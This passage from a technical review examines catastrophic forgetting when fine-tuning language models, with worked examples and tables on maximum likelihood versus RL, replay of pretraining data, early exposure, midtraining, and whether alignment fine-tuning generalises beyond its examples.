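An extreme case shows why maximum likelihood gives a model no reason to remember. Imagine a model that already represents old and new text perfectly and only has to learn how often to produce each. Its distribution is

$$\pi_w(y)=w\,p_{\text{old}}(y)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}(y),$$

and the weight w on old text starts at 0.5. We now train it only on new text. If no text belongs to both kinds, a new text y has probability (1 − w)p_new(y), so the average loss is

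$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\log \pi_w(y)=-\log(1-w)+\text{constant}.$$

This is smallest at w = 0. Any probability reserved for old text is wasted, because no training example ever falls there.

Setting w = 1/(1 + e^{−φ}) keeps w between 0 and 1 while gradient descent adjusts φ. The gradient with respect to φ is w, so a step with learning rate 1 subtracts w from φ. The first step takes φ from 0 to −0.5 and w from 0.50 to 0.38. After 5 steps w is 0.17, after 10 it is 0.09, and after 100 it is about 0.01. The weight falls more slowly as it gets smaller and never reaches zero.

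Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove that the collapse happens for any two distinct distributions, even when they overlap. When they do overlap, the gradient on φ is w minus the average probability the model gives to a new text having come from the old component. For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread whose centres are four standard deviations apart, that probability is at most 0.07 when w is 0.5, so the overlap reduces the initial gradient from 0.50 to no less than 0.43.

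They contrast this with training that minimises reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs instead of over the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,p^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{p^*(y)}\right].$$

Here p* is a target distribution that keeps some share of old text. The objective is minimised when the model gives old text the same share as the target does, so the weight on old text does not fall to zero. The paper also shows that, when the two kinds of text are far apart, this objective hardly changes an old component that is already correct.

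However, the comparison changes two things at once. The reverse-KL target includes old text, while the maximum-likelihood training data do not. Computing both directions for the same half-and-half target separates the two effects:

| Weight on old text | Forward KL, new text only | Forward KL, half-and-half target | Reverse KL, half-and-half target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.131 |
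| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

In this model, old text survives only if the target contains it, whichever direction of KL is used. Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, but minimising reverse KL towards new text alone would also drive the weight on old text to zero. When the target includes old text, both directions preserve it, and forward KL penalises losing it more heavily.

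The two-mode model also has no prompts. A real language model could in principle learn to write the new kind of text only after prompts like those in the fine-tuning set, and behave as before after other prompts. How well it does this depends on how much of the network the two behaviours share, which the theory doesn't cover.

### What reinforcement learning uses as its target

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and training favours those that earn a high reward. A common version penalises the model for moving away from its starting distribution π₀. *Retaining by Doing* gives the distribution that this version aims for:

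$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments reward correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, and use τ = 0.05. The formula then multiplies the weight of a correct answer by e²⁰, nearly 500 million, relative to a wrong one. Wrong answers practically vanish, but the correct ones keep the proportions they had in the starting model.

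Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways, and someone fine-tunes it on another model's solutions, which always use the longer way:

| Answer | Starting model | RL target | Other model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Correct, long | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

RL and fine-tuning both reach perfect accuracy, but RL's final distribution has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting one, the lowest possible for a distribution made up only of correct answers. The divergence for fine-tuning is 2.30.

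*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) explains the advantage of RL similarly. It argues that on-policy training, which uses the current model's own responses, is biased towards solutions close to the starting model.

### Same prompts, different responses

*Retaining by Doing* tested how much the source of the training responses affects forgetting. The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering academic questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. For each task, every method used the same prompts. SFT used correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B, while an RL method called GRPO used responses generated by the model being trained.

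The table gives the change on the training task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

| Model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
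| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO avoided forgetting even though it gained far more than SFT on Countdown, so learning less doesn't explain the result. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. The results also held with REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't score each response against others as GRPO does. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers. It learned less than GRPO, but its drop was below 1 point on MMLU and Countdown and at most 7.7 points on IFEval.

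Self-distillation was an earlier way to make fine-tuning data more familiar to the model. In 2024, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite each reference response in its own words before training, and reported less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* tried a related method, Self-SFT, with mixed results. In Self-SFT, the starting model writes several responses to each prompt and is then trained only on the correct ones. For the smallest Llama model, using its own responses reduced the drop from 26.2 to 6.9 points when training on IFEval, but increased it from 28.9 to 34.6 points on MMLU.

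The starting model tends to assign high probability to its own responses, so the Self-SFT results suggest that choosing low-perplexity data may not prevent forgetting. This is probably because the responses stay fixed while the model changes, so they keep training it towards the same wording even after it has learned the task. Replacing them with new ones at the start of each pass through the data left little or no forgetting in tests on two Qwen models and two tasks.

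They also checked whether the KL divergence between the starting and the trained model predicts forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues had found mostly on synthetic tasks. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation was only 0.52. But pooling the tasks can obscure the relation, because the divergences on Countdown are many times larger than on the others. Within each task, the rank correlations across the six published results are 1.00 for IFEval, 0.66 for MMLU and 0.49 for Countdown. KL clearly separates GRPO from both kinds of SFT, but it doesn't reliably predict which kind of SFT forgets more.

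RL and SFT produced similar amounts of forgetting among the models that Harmon and colleagues compared. This is much weaker evidence than an experiment with fixed prompts, because these were finished models with different data and training recipes. On-policy training can also make a model lose an ability if it rarely samples responses that use it. If a model produces some kind of response only 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 responses will contain no example of it, and those updates do nothing to maintain it.

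Since the prompts are the same, a density map built on topic would show the same gaps for the Llama model that lost 38.5 points under SFT and the one that lost nothing under GRPO. A developer therefore can't predict from a topic map alone how much a model will forget. Topic may still matter, since none of the experiments varied the topics while keeping the source of the responses fixed. A map of the responses might distinguish text by Llama 3.3 70B from the model's own text, but it couldn't show when in training the model wrote a response.

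### Tokens that the new data leave out

Vocabulary is one part of the input distribution that clearly can affect forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, without any of the original pretraining data, and measured the rise in loss on English text and code. They traced much of the rise to the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. A model has one output embedding for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token as a candidate for the next one by comparing that token's embedding with the model's internal state.

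If h is the internal state and p_t the probability of token t, the gradient for that token's output embedding is

$$(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h,$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is never the correct token, so every position in the corpus pushes its score down slightly and nothing pushes it back up.

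These pushes would be negligible if the optimiser left them small, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales them. It divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε. A steady gradient of size g therefore produces a step of about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{g+\varepsilon}.$$

With g = 0.00000005 and the default ε of 0.00000001, the step is 83% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 reduces it to 0.05%. Han and colleagues raised ε for the output embeddings only, which removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings, without a measurable loss of learning. They left out the eighth, the smallest Pythia model, because its training collapsed at the learning rate they would otherwise have used. The range also somewhat overstates the reduction, because it uses a three-run average of 43.8% for the 410-million-parameter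 Pythia model, whose average over six runs was 32.7%.

Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the body of the network removed at most 12%.

The finding also gives developers something they can compute before training, using only token counts. Han and colleagues call it vocabulary deficiency: the share of tokens in the old text that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. The table shows it for two of their models, with forgetting in nats:

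| New corpus | Deficiency, Pythia-1.4B | Forgetting | Deficiency, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.056 | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.083 | 52.5% | 0.181 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.512 | 61.3% | 0.626 |

Vocabulary deficiency correctly ranks the three corpora by forgetting for both models, but it predicts the amount of forgetting poorly. For Qwen, mathematics and code differ by two percentage points in deficiency but by a factor of seven in forgetting. Korean also differs from English in much more than vocabulary, so three corpora are too few to establish that deficiency causes the ranking.

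The result applies less well to ordinary instruction tuning. In three models trained on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, raising ε for the output embeddings removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 45%, but the models also learned less. With a Korean version of Alpaca, raising ε removed 30% to 43%. Raising ε therefore seems to reduce forgetting substantially when training on a new language, but only slightly with most English alignment data.

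### Learning rate, curvature and long pretraining

The same data can cause very different amounts of forgetting under different training settings. In *Retaining by Doing*, lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting under Self-SFT, but the model then performed worse on the training task, even with five times as many passes through the data. For the smallest Pythia model, Han and colleagues measured a rise in loss of 3.1 nats at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 1.4 nats at 0.00003, equivalent to multiplying perplexity by about 22 and 4.

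Curvature helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. Near a minimum, moving a parameter by a distance d raises the loss on the old data by about ½cd², where c is the curvature in that direction. With a curvature of 4, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 and a move of 0.2 raises it by 0.08. With a curvature of 16, a move of only 0.1 raises it by 0.08. An update of a given size should therefore cause more forgetting in a model at a sharp minimum, where curvature is high, than in one at a flat minimum.

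Long pretraining may make models more sensitive to such updates. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared instruction-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that longer pretraining makes any change to the parameters more harmful to the model. If so, two models with almost identical pretraining distributions could forget different amounts after training on the same fine-tuning data.

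Longer fine-tuning can also increase forgetting. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-12B on Korean, forgetting grew from 0.044 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million. A short trial run can therefore underestimate how much a large model will forget in a longer one.

None of these causes shows up in a comparison of the corpora. To attribute a difference in forgetting to the data, one has to keep the model, learning rate and number of training steps fixed, or tune the learning rate separately for each dataset and compare runs that learned the new task equally well.

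### Whether more distant data cause more forgetting

A fine-tuning set further from the pretraining corpus may not always cause more forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained image classifiers on one task after another and found the most forgetting when the tasks were moderately similar. A likely reason is that very similar tasks can share the same internal features and very different ones can use separate features, while learning a moderately similar task changes features that the earlier task relies on.

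The two-mode theory contains a comparable effect. Under reverse KL, the pull on the old component depends on how far apart the components are, multiplied by the probability of mistaking an old text for a new one. For a half-and-half target, the formula of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan gives these upper limits for that product:

| Distance in standard deviations | Upper limit on the pull |
|---|---|
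| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.03 |

The limit is highest when components are a moderate distance apart, because components that nearly coincide have little distance between them and components that are far apart are almost never confused.

When a model is trained by maximum likelihood on new text alone, its weight on the old distribution falls towards zero, however close the new distribution is to the old. Losing that weight does more harm when the new text is a worse substitute for the old, so forgetting should increase steadily with the distance between them. The ranking of mathematics, code and Korean fits this pattern, but it involves only three corpora. On-policy training may also cause forgetting at large distances, as RL did in a simulation from *Retaining by Doing* when the new target lay far enough from anything the starting model produced.

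These results use different measures of distance and come from very different models, from image classifiers to pairs of bell curves, so they don't settle what happens with text embeddings. But they are enough to show that a single distance between two corpora is a poor predictor of forgetting. Testing how distance relates to forgetting would require a series of fine-tuning sets at increasing distances, with the source of the responses, the learning rate and the gain on the new task kept as equal as possible.

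### Whether the ability is gone or only suppressed

A model that fails a question after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge to answer it. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code embedded their answers in Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them. Others gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Code models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the team tested them with an ordinary chat prompt, but much of that loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

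The two-mode model shows how a prompt can have such a large effect. Suppose training has reduced the weight on old behaviour to 0.01, and a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the old behaviour as under the new. The odds in favour of the old behaviour are then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1{,}000\approx 10,$$

so the model returns to it about 91% of the time. Without such a prompt, the same model would show the old behaviour 1% of the time and appear to have lost it. *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining recovered seemingly forgotten abilities.

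Some forgetting is harder to reverse. Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift in the output embeddings after training, but their best edits recovered less than 5% of the lost performance. Removing the drift entirely also damaged what the model had learned from the new text. They conclude that other changes during training had compensated for the drift, so reversing it alone leaves the network mismatched. The wrong prompt is unlikely to explain this forgetting, because the test texts were ordinary English and code, which should have been enough to bring back the old behaviour.

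Prompting and brief retraining can help show whether a model has lost an ability or still has it but fails to use it. If five worked examples in the prompt restore the score, the model still has the ability and mainly needs to recognise the task. If prompting fails, researchers can retrain the model on fifty examples and test it on questions whose answers those examples don't contain. For example, fifty arithmetic problems can't teach a model capital cities, so if retraining on them restores its geography score, the model had not lost those facts. If the score doesn't recover, the facts may be gone, although failing to retrieve them doesn't prove it.

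## Mixing pretraining and fine-tuning data to limit forgetting

The simplest defence against forgetting is replay, which means mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. In the two-mode example above, the model retained the old text only when the training target included it. A developer has to decide how much text to replay, which text to choose, and whether to start mixing during pretraining. The evidence is strongest on the amount. In small models, a mixture with 1% pretraining text avoids most of the rise in pretraining loss. Much less is known about which text works best, and no published study seems to test text from coverage gaps.

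### How much pretraining text to add

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied the amount at Apple in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on a web corpus called RedPajamaV2. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 domains from the Pile, including Wikipedia, GitHub code and emails, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens per domain. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. This formula fits the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

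$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

Here D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining text. The other five constants differ between domains. Forgetting increases with D, because a larger dataset takes more steps to learn, and decreases with N. In this formula, replaying a share p of pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

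For GitHub code, the constants are A = 85, B = 1,512, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05. With the smallest model, the largest dataset and no replay, the middle term is

$$85\times\frac{(3\times10^{7})^{0.33}}{(4.1\times10^{7})^{0.61}}\approx 0.57.$$

With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is about 16, and 16^0.61 is about 5.5, so the middle term falls to 0.10. After adding E, the predicted rise in loss is 0.62 nats without replay and 0.15 with it. Perplexity on web text would therefore rise by 85% without replay and 17% with it.

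The same calculation for three domains, with 30 million fine-tuning tokens, gives these rises in nats:

| Fine-tuning text | 41M model, no replay | 41M model, 1% replay | 1.27B model, no replay | 1.27B model, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GitHub code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

(The published exponents have only two decimal places, which could change the middle term by about a fifth.)

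Replay helps most when the fine-tuning text is least like web text. With 1% replay, the larger model's remaining loss is almost entirely E, which more replay can't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ends at a very low rate, and any further training at a higher rate undoes some of the benefit of ending low, even if the data are all pretraining text.

The formula is less useful for choosing between 1% and 5% replay in larger models. Its average error is 0.49% of the total loss, or about 0.015 nats if that loss is about 3 nats. This is more than the 0.013 nats that, by the formula's estimate, replay could still remove for the larger model trained on code.

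Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models with only 4 million tokens of target data. With the best amount of replay, the models reached a loss that would otherwise have required 1.87 times as much target data for Flan instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Replay also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. It probably helps because varied text slows overfitting to a small dataset. A replay share well above 1% is therefore worth trying when target data are scarce.

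### What the 1% result covers

The abstract of the Apple paper says that 1% replay "prevents" forgetting, Apple's summary page says it "shields" against it, and the paper's conclusion says it "helps mitigate" it. "Helps mitigate" is the most accurate. Bethune and colleagues measured the loss on held-out RedPajamaV2 text at the point in each run where the loss on the new domain was lowest, and training past that point would probably cause more forgetting. They also estimate that the smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when trained on scientific papers, apparently even with 1% replay.

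The fine-tuning data were raw documents, with no instructions or chosen responses, so the result may not hold for alignment fine-tuning. The models were also pretrained on only 100 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 850. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained on far more data had little spare capacity and could not learn new text without forgetting old text, even with replay.

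A stable pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three knowledge and science benchmarks. Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining corpus, so the researchers replayed Olmo 3 pretraining text instead. Replay with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. It presumably lowered the model's loss on Olmo 3 text, so a developer who tracked only that loss would have concluded that replay was working.

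Some evidence supports using pretraining loss as a proxy for a model's abilities. Earlier research found that models with equal pretraining loss perform about equally well on other tasks. But two models that reach the same loss through pretraining may be more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version, so it is safer to track both the pretraining loss and a few tests of the abilities that matter.

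### Which text to replay

If the starting model has already had alignment fine-tuning, replaying web text gives it few examples of following instructions or refusing requests. Data from the stage that taught those behaviours are a more natural choice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers published its post-training data. Jupiter-N's fine-tuning mixture includes some of those conversations as well as new responses from the unmodified Nemotron model.

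Random selection is the usual baseline, but several studies have tried to replay what the model is most likely to forget:

- *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (2024) uses examples that the model got right before fine-tuning and now gets wrong. Making these half of the replayed data gave a better balance of old and new performance than random replay in both settings tested. Finding them requires running the current model on many old examples, which leaves less compute for training.
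- *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) forecasts which examples the model will forget. Replaying three small batches of them limited forgetting about as well as replaying somewhere between six and fifteen random batches. However, more random replay sometimes made forgetting worse when the model was correcting a single mistake, so this exchange rate may not be reliable.
- *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* replays old examples more often if it predicts greater forgetting, and reports some statistically significant improvements over random replay. One version needs a complete trial run of fine-tuning first. A cheaper version replays random examples for the first 10% of training and uses the forgetting seen by then to choose the rest.

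*Replay on Demand* (2026) selects each training batch from old and new examples together. It scores each example by its reducible loss, roughly the part of the loss that more training could remove. These scores determine both how much old text to replay and which text.

*Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) describes the closest method to choosing replay from a density map. It picks a fixed number of examples so that as many old examples as possible lie within a distance δ of one of them in the embedding space. This spreads the replayed text over the old data but ignores the new data, so it doesn't favour coverage gaps. AITP does use text from gaps, but it rewrites that text as question-and-answer pairs instead of replaying it.

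Random replay already includes plenty of text from coverage gaps. In one of the Apple runs with 1% replay, the model had seen about 576 replayed sequences, or about 600,000 tokens, by the best checkpoint. If gaps hold 12% of the corpus, about 69 of those sequences would come from them. Deliberately choosing replay text from gaps is more likely to matter for rare subjects. A subject that makes up 0.1% of the corpus has a 56% chance of not appearing in 576 random sequences.

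A direct test would fine-tune the same model on the same examples with five kinds of replay:

| Replayed text | What it would show |
|---|---|
| None | How much the model forgets, and where |
| Random pretraining text | The benefit of replay in general |
| Text from coverage gaps | Whether missing subjects need replay most |
| Text from regions dense in both corpora | Whether replay helps even when fine-tuning already covers the subject |
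| Text that a trial run shows the model forgets | Whether measuring forgetting is better than inferring it from density |

Each kind of replay text would need the same number of tokens, the same range of learning rates and several training runs. The researchers would measure loss separately inside and outside the gaps, and test the model's abilities. They should repeat the experiment with on-policy responses, which may cause so little forgetting that the choice of replay text doesn't matter.

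### Why a single checkpoint misleads

Because a low learning rate limits both forgetting and learning, comparing two methods also requires accounting for how much each model learned. Suppose two methods give these losses at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Method A, new task | Method A, old task | Method B, new task | Method B, old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
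| Medium | 1.70 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| High | 1.60 | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.90 |

When A and B both reach a new-task loss of 1.70, the old-task loss is 1.65 for A and 1.55 for B. When both reach 1.60, it is 1.85 for A and 1.70 for B. B is therefore the better method for anyone who needs the new task learned to either level. A seems to forget less when the two are compared at the same learning rate, because its old-task loss is always lower, but it has also learned less of the new task each time.

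Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, avoid this mistake by comparing trade-off curves. For each method, they train many checkpoints with different settings and discard any that are worse on both losses than another checkpoint. The remaining checkpoints form the curve. Testing more settings for one method tends to improve its curve by luck, so each method should be tested with the same number of settings.

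### Mixing fine-tuning data into pretraining

Feng and colleagues studied what happens when a developer mixes some fine-tuning data into pretraining, which they call early exposure. In their experiments, a developer pretrains a model on C4, a web corpus, and then trains it on a specialised dataset, such as texts about music. A user then fine-tunes it on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, the developer also includes between a quarter and all of the specialised data in pretraining, without repeating any text there. For the 135-million-parameter model, the full specialised dataset is 300 million tokens, or about 3% of pretraining.

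Before the chemistry training, models with and without early exposure had almost the same loss on music. Afterwards, the models with more early exposure had lower loss on music. A developer who tested the models only before release would have seen no reason to prefer early exposure.

Those models had also seen more music text in total. To remove this advantage, Feng and colleagues let every model see the music data exactly once and varied how much of it came during pretraining. A larger pretraining share made the music loss worse before the chemistry training but better after it. They conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, but they also report that retention kept improving as the pretraining share rose. An intermediate split is therefore best only for a developer who also cares about performance before the user's fine-tuning.

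They explain the benefit of early exposure with a simplified linear model. Early exposure lets the model develop features that only the specialised data use, and later training on other data does not change those features. Without early exposure, the model has to alter features that other tasks share, and later training can overwrite them. The proof assumes that the user's data never activate the specialised features, which real data are unlikely to satisfy completely.

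The results were weaker for the 1-billion-parameter model. Early exposure still improved the trade-off for music and for Tulu 3, a modern instruction set. For Flan instructions, it didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the instructions and learning the new task, but it did help preserve performance on C4. Adding replay to the second stage also had little effect on that trade-off.

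A test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gives some support at a larger scale. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on chemistry caused the least forgetting on instruction examples that the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, forgetting was about a quarter as large for those the base model predicted well as for those it predicted poorly. The base model's loss may therefore help predict which fine-tuning examples a model will forget in later training.

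Early exposure can also reduce forgetting in the first round of fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% coming from a music, chemistry or mathematical-proof dataset. At 5%, each dataset was repeated about 33 times. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, these models had lower loss on specialised and general text than models without early exposure. Replaying general text at 10% or 20% during fine-tuning did not close the gap on music.

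Early exposure should help most when pretraining contains little similar text, but measuring similarity is difficult. When Baek and colleagues varied the amount of Japanese in pretraining before training on translation, five similarity measures, including MAUVE and a classifier test, all tracked the benefit closely. Across the music, chemistry and proof datasets, the same measures disagreed about which was closest to the pretraining corpus. Only the loss of an ordinary model after fine-tuning ranked the three benefits correctly. (Pretraining on texts about how AI systems behave is a related idea that the next section takes up.)

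### An intermediate training stage

A developer can also add the specialised data partway through pretraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, argue that such a stage works as a bridge between the two distributions. If L_old is the pretraining loss and L_new is the fine-tuning loss, then for a small enough learning rate η,

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_k \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta_k)\;+\;S\,\eta\,\big(L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{new}}^{\min}\big),$$

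where θ_k are the parameters after k steps and S is the greatest curvature of the old loss. The last term depends on how much the model still has to learn when fine-tuning begins. Midtraining on similar data reduces that amount and so lowers the limit on forgetting, although actual forgetting can be anywhere below the limit.

They tested this on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, using C4 for pretraining. For the largest model, the table shows how midtraining changed the losses after fine-tuning, compared with continuing on C4 alone:

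| Fine-tuning data | Data added in midtraining | Change in new-task loss | Change in C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 20% code | −0.286 | −0.005 |
| School mathematics | 12% mathematics | −0.091 | −0.116 |
| LIMA conversations | 5% Flan instructions | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Midtraining helped with code and mathematics, which are scarce in C4, but barely helped with the conversations. That is discouraging for alignment fine-tuning, although the reason may just be that Flan's short task answers are a poor match for LIMA's long ones.

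The best proportion of code also depends on when it enters pretraining. A mixture with 80% code gave the lowest loss on code when introduced early, but did much worse than 10% when introduced late. The main code mixture began after only 12.6 billion of the 128 billion training tokens, so it is closer to early exposure than to the short final stage used for Olmo 3.

Liu and colleagues also recommend keeping some general text in the mixture. Their 160-million-parameter model did better on both code and C4 when trained on a mixture with 20% code than when switched entirely to code. The switched run used about twice as many code tokens, so the mixed run's advantage didn't come from more code. But the mixed run also introduced code much earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the general text.

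### Costs and signs of failure

If a share ρ of the training steps goes to replay, seeing the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. This adds 1% more steps for ρ = 0.01, 25% for ρ = 0.2 and 100% for ρ = 0.5. Replay can still save time because it allows a higher learning rate. In experiments with English and Spanish, Marek and colleagues found that models with replay could learn quickly without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes.

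Early exposure costs far more, because it requires pretraining a new model. Baek and colleagues estimate that a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter one only after processing about a trillion tokens in use. Most people who fine-tune models also can't change the pretraining data.

Some problems are recognisable during training:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
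|---|---|---|
| The new-task loss stops improving at a higher level than without replay | Too much replay, or too little spare capacity | Less replay or a larger model |
| Loss falls on the replayed texts but rises on other pretraining text | The run repeats the same few texts too often | A larger and more varied pool |
| Pretraining loss stays level but benchmark scores fall | The replayed text doesn't exercise the tested abilities | Data from the stage that taught them |
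| With early exposure, loss on held-out specialised text starts rising during pretraining | Too many repetitions of a small dataset | A smaller share, or a later start |

The last problem can arise even when the specialised data are a tiny share of pretraining. If a dataset of 3 million tokens makes up 0.1% of 200 billion pretraining tokens, each text appears about 67 times.

### Replay without the original corpus

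If the pretraining corpus is secret, replay data can come from a public corpus or from text the model generates, the same substitutes used in a density comparison. Kotha and Liang used SlimPajama, an open web corpus, for their Basque experiment with Llama. The Verilog experiment shows the risk of replaying a different corpus with an ordinary next-token loss, since the model has to learn that corpus as well as the new task.

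Using text generated by the model itself avoids this problem. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produces text much like pretraining data when prompted with only the start-of-text marker. In Marek and colleagues' paper, the first three samples begin like a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Since the ordinary loss minimises forward KL, training on enough text from the original model keeps the new model's predictions close to the old ones.

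One can also apply a KL penalty directly, by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities for every possible next token. This requires running the original model on the replayed text too, but it gives a less noisy signal than training on one sampled token at a time. In the Verilog experiment, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting both with Olmo 3 text and with the model's own text. It is probably the safest choice when the available corpus differs from the original one, because it trains the model only to keep its existing predictions.

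## How far alignment fine-tuning reaches beyond its own examples

Besides causing forgetting, alignment fine-tuning can change too little, if a model learns to be honest or to refuse harmful requests only in situations like those in its training examples. The coverage argument gives a reason to expect this:

1. Pretraining gives a model abilities in many regions of the embedding space.
2. The alignment data cover only a few of those regions.
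3. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only near its examples.
4. In regions without alignment examples, the model therefore keeps both its abilities and its unaligned behaviour.

Few people would dispute the claim about abilities, and a density comparison can check the claim about coverage. The claim that fine-tuning changes behaviour only near its examples (locality) is much less certain. Developers would need alignment examples in every region if locality were strictly true, but only a few hundred examples on any subject if it were entirely false. The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that the model's behaviour after pretraining is unaligned.

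### A thousand examples and a change of style

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known argument that alignment fine-tuning generalises far beyond its own examples. *LIMA* (2023) defines it as the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. The LIMA training set has 1,000 prompts with responses, mostly from question-and-answer forums or written by hand, and training on it produced a model that follows instructions well.

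LIMA's prompts were deliberately diverse and only the style of the responses was uniform, so it is not a strict test of whether the effects of fine-tuning stay local to its examples. The training set covers many kinds of prompt thinly, and its success suggests that alignment doesn't need dense coverage. Generalising to kinds of prompt with no examples is harder, and testing it would require a narrow training set, such as a thousand examples about cookery.

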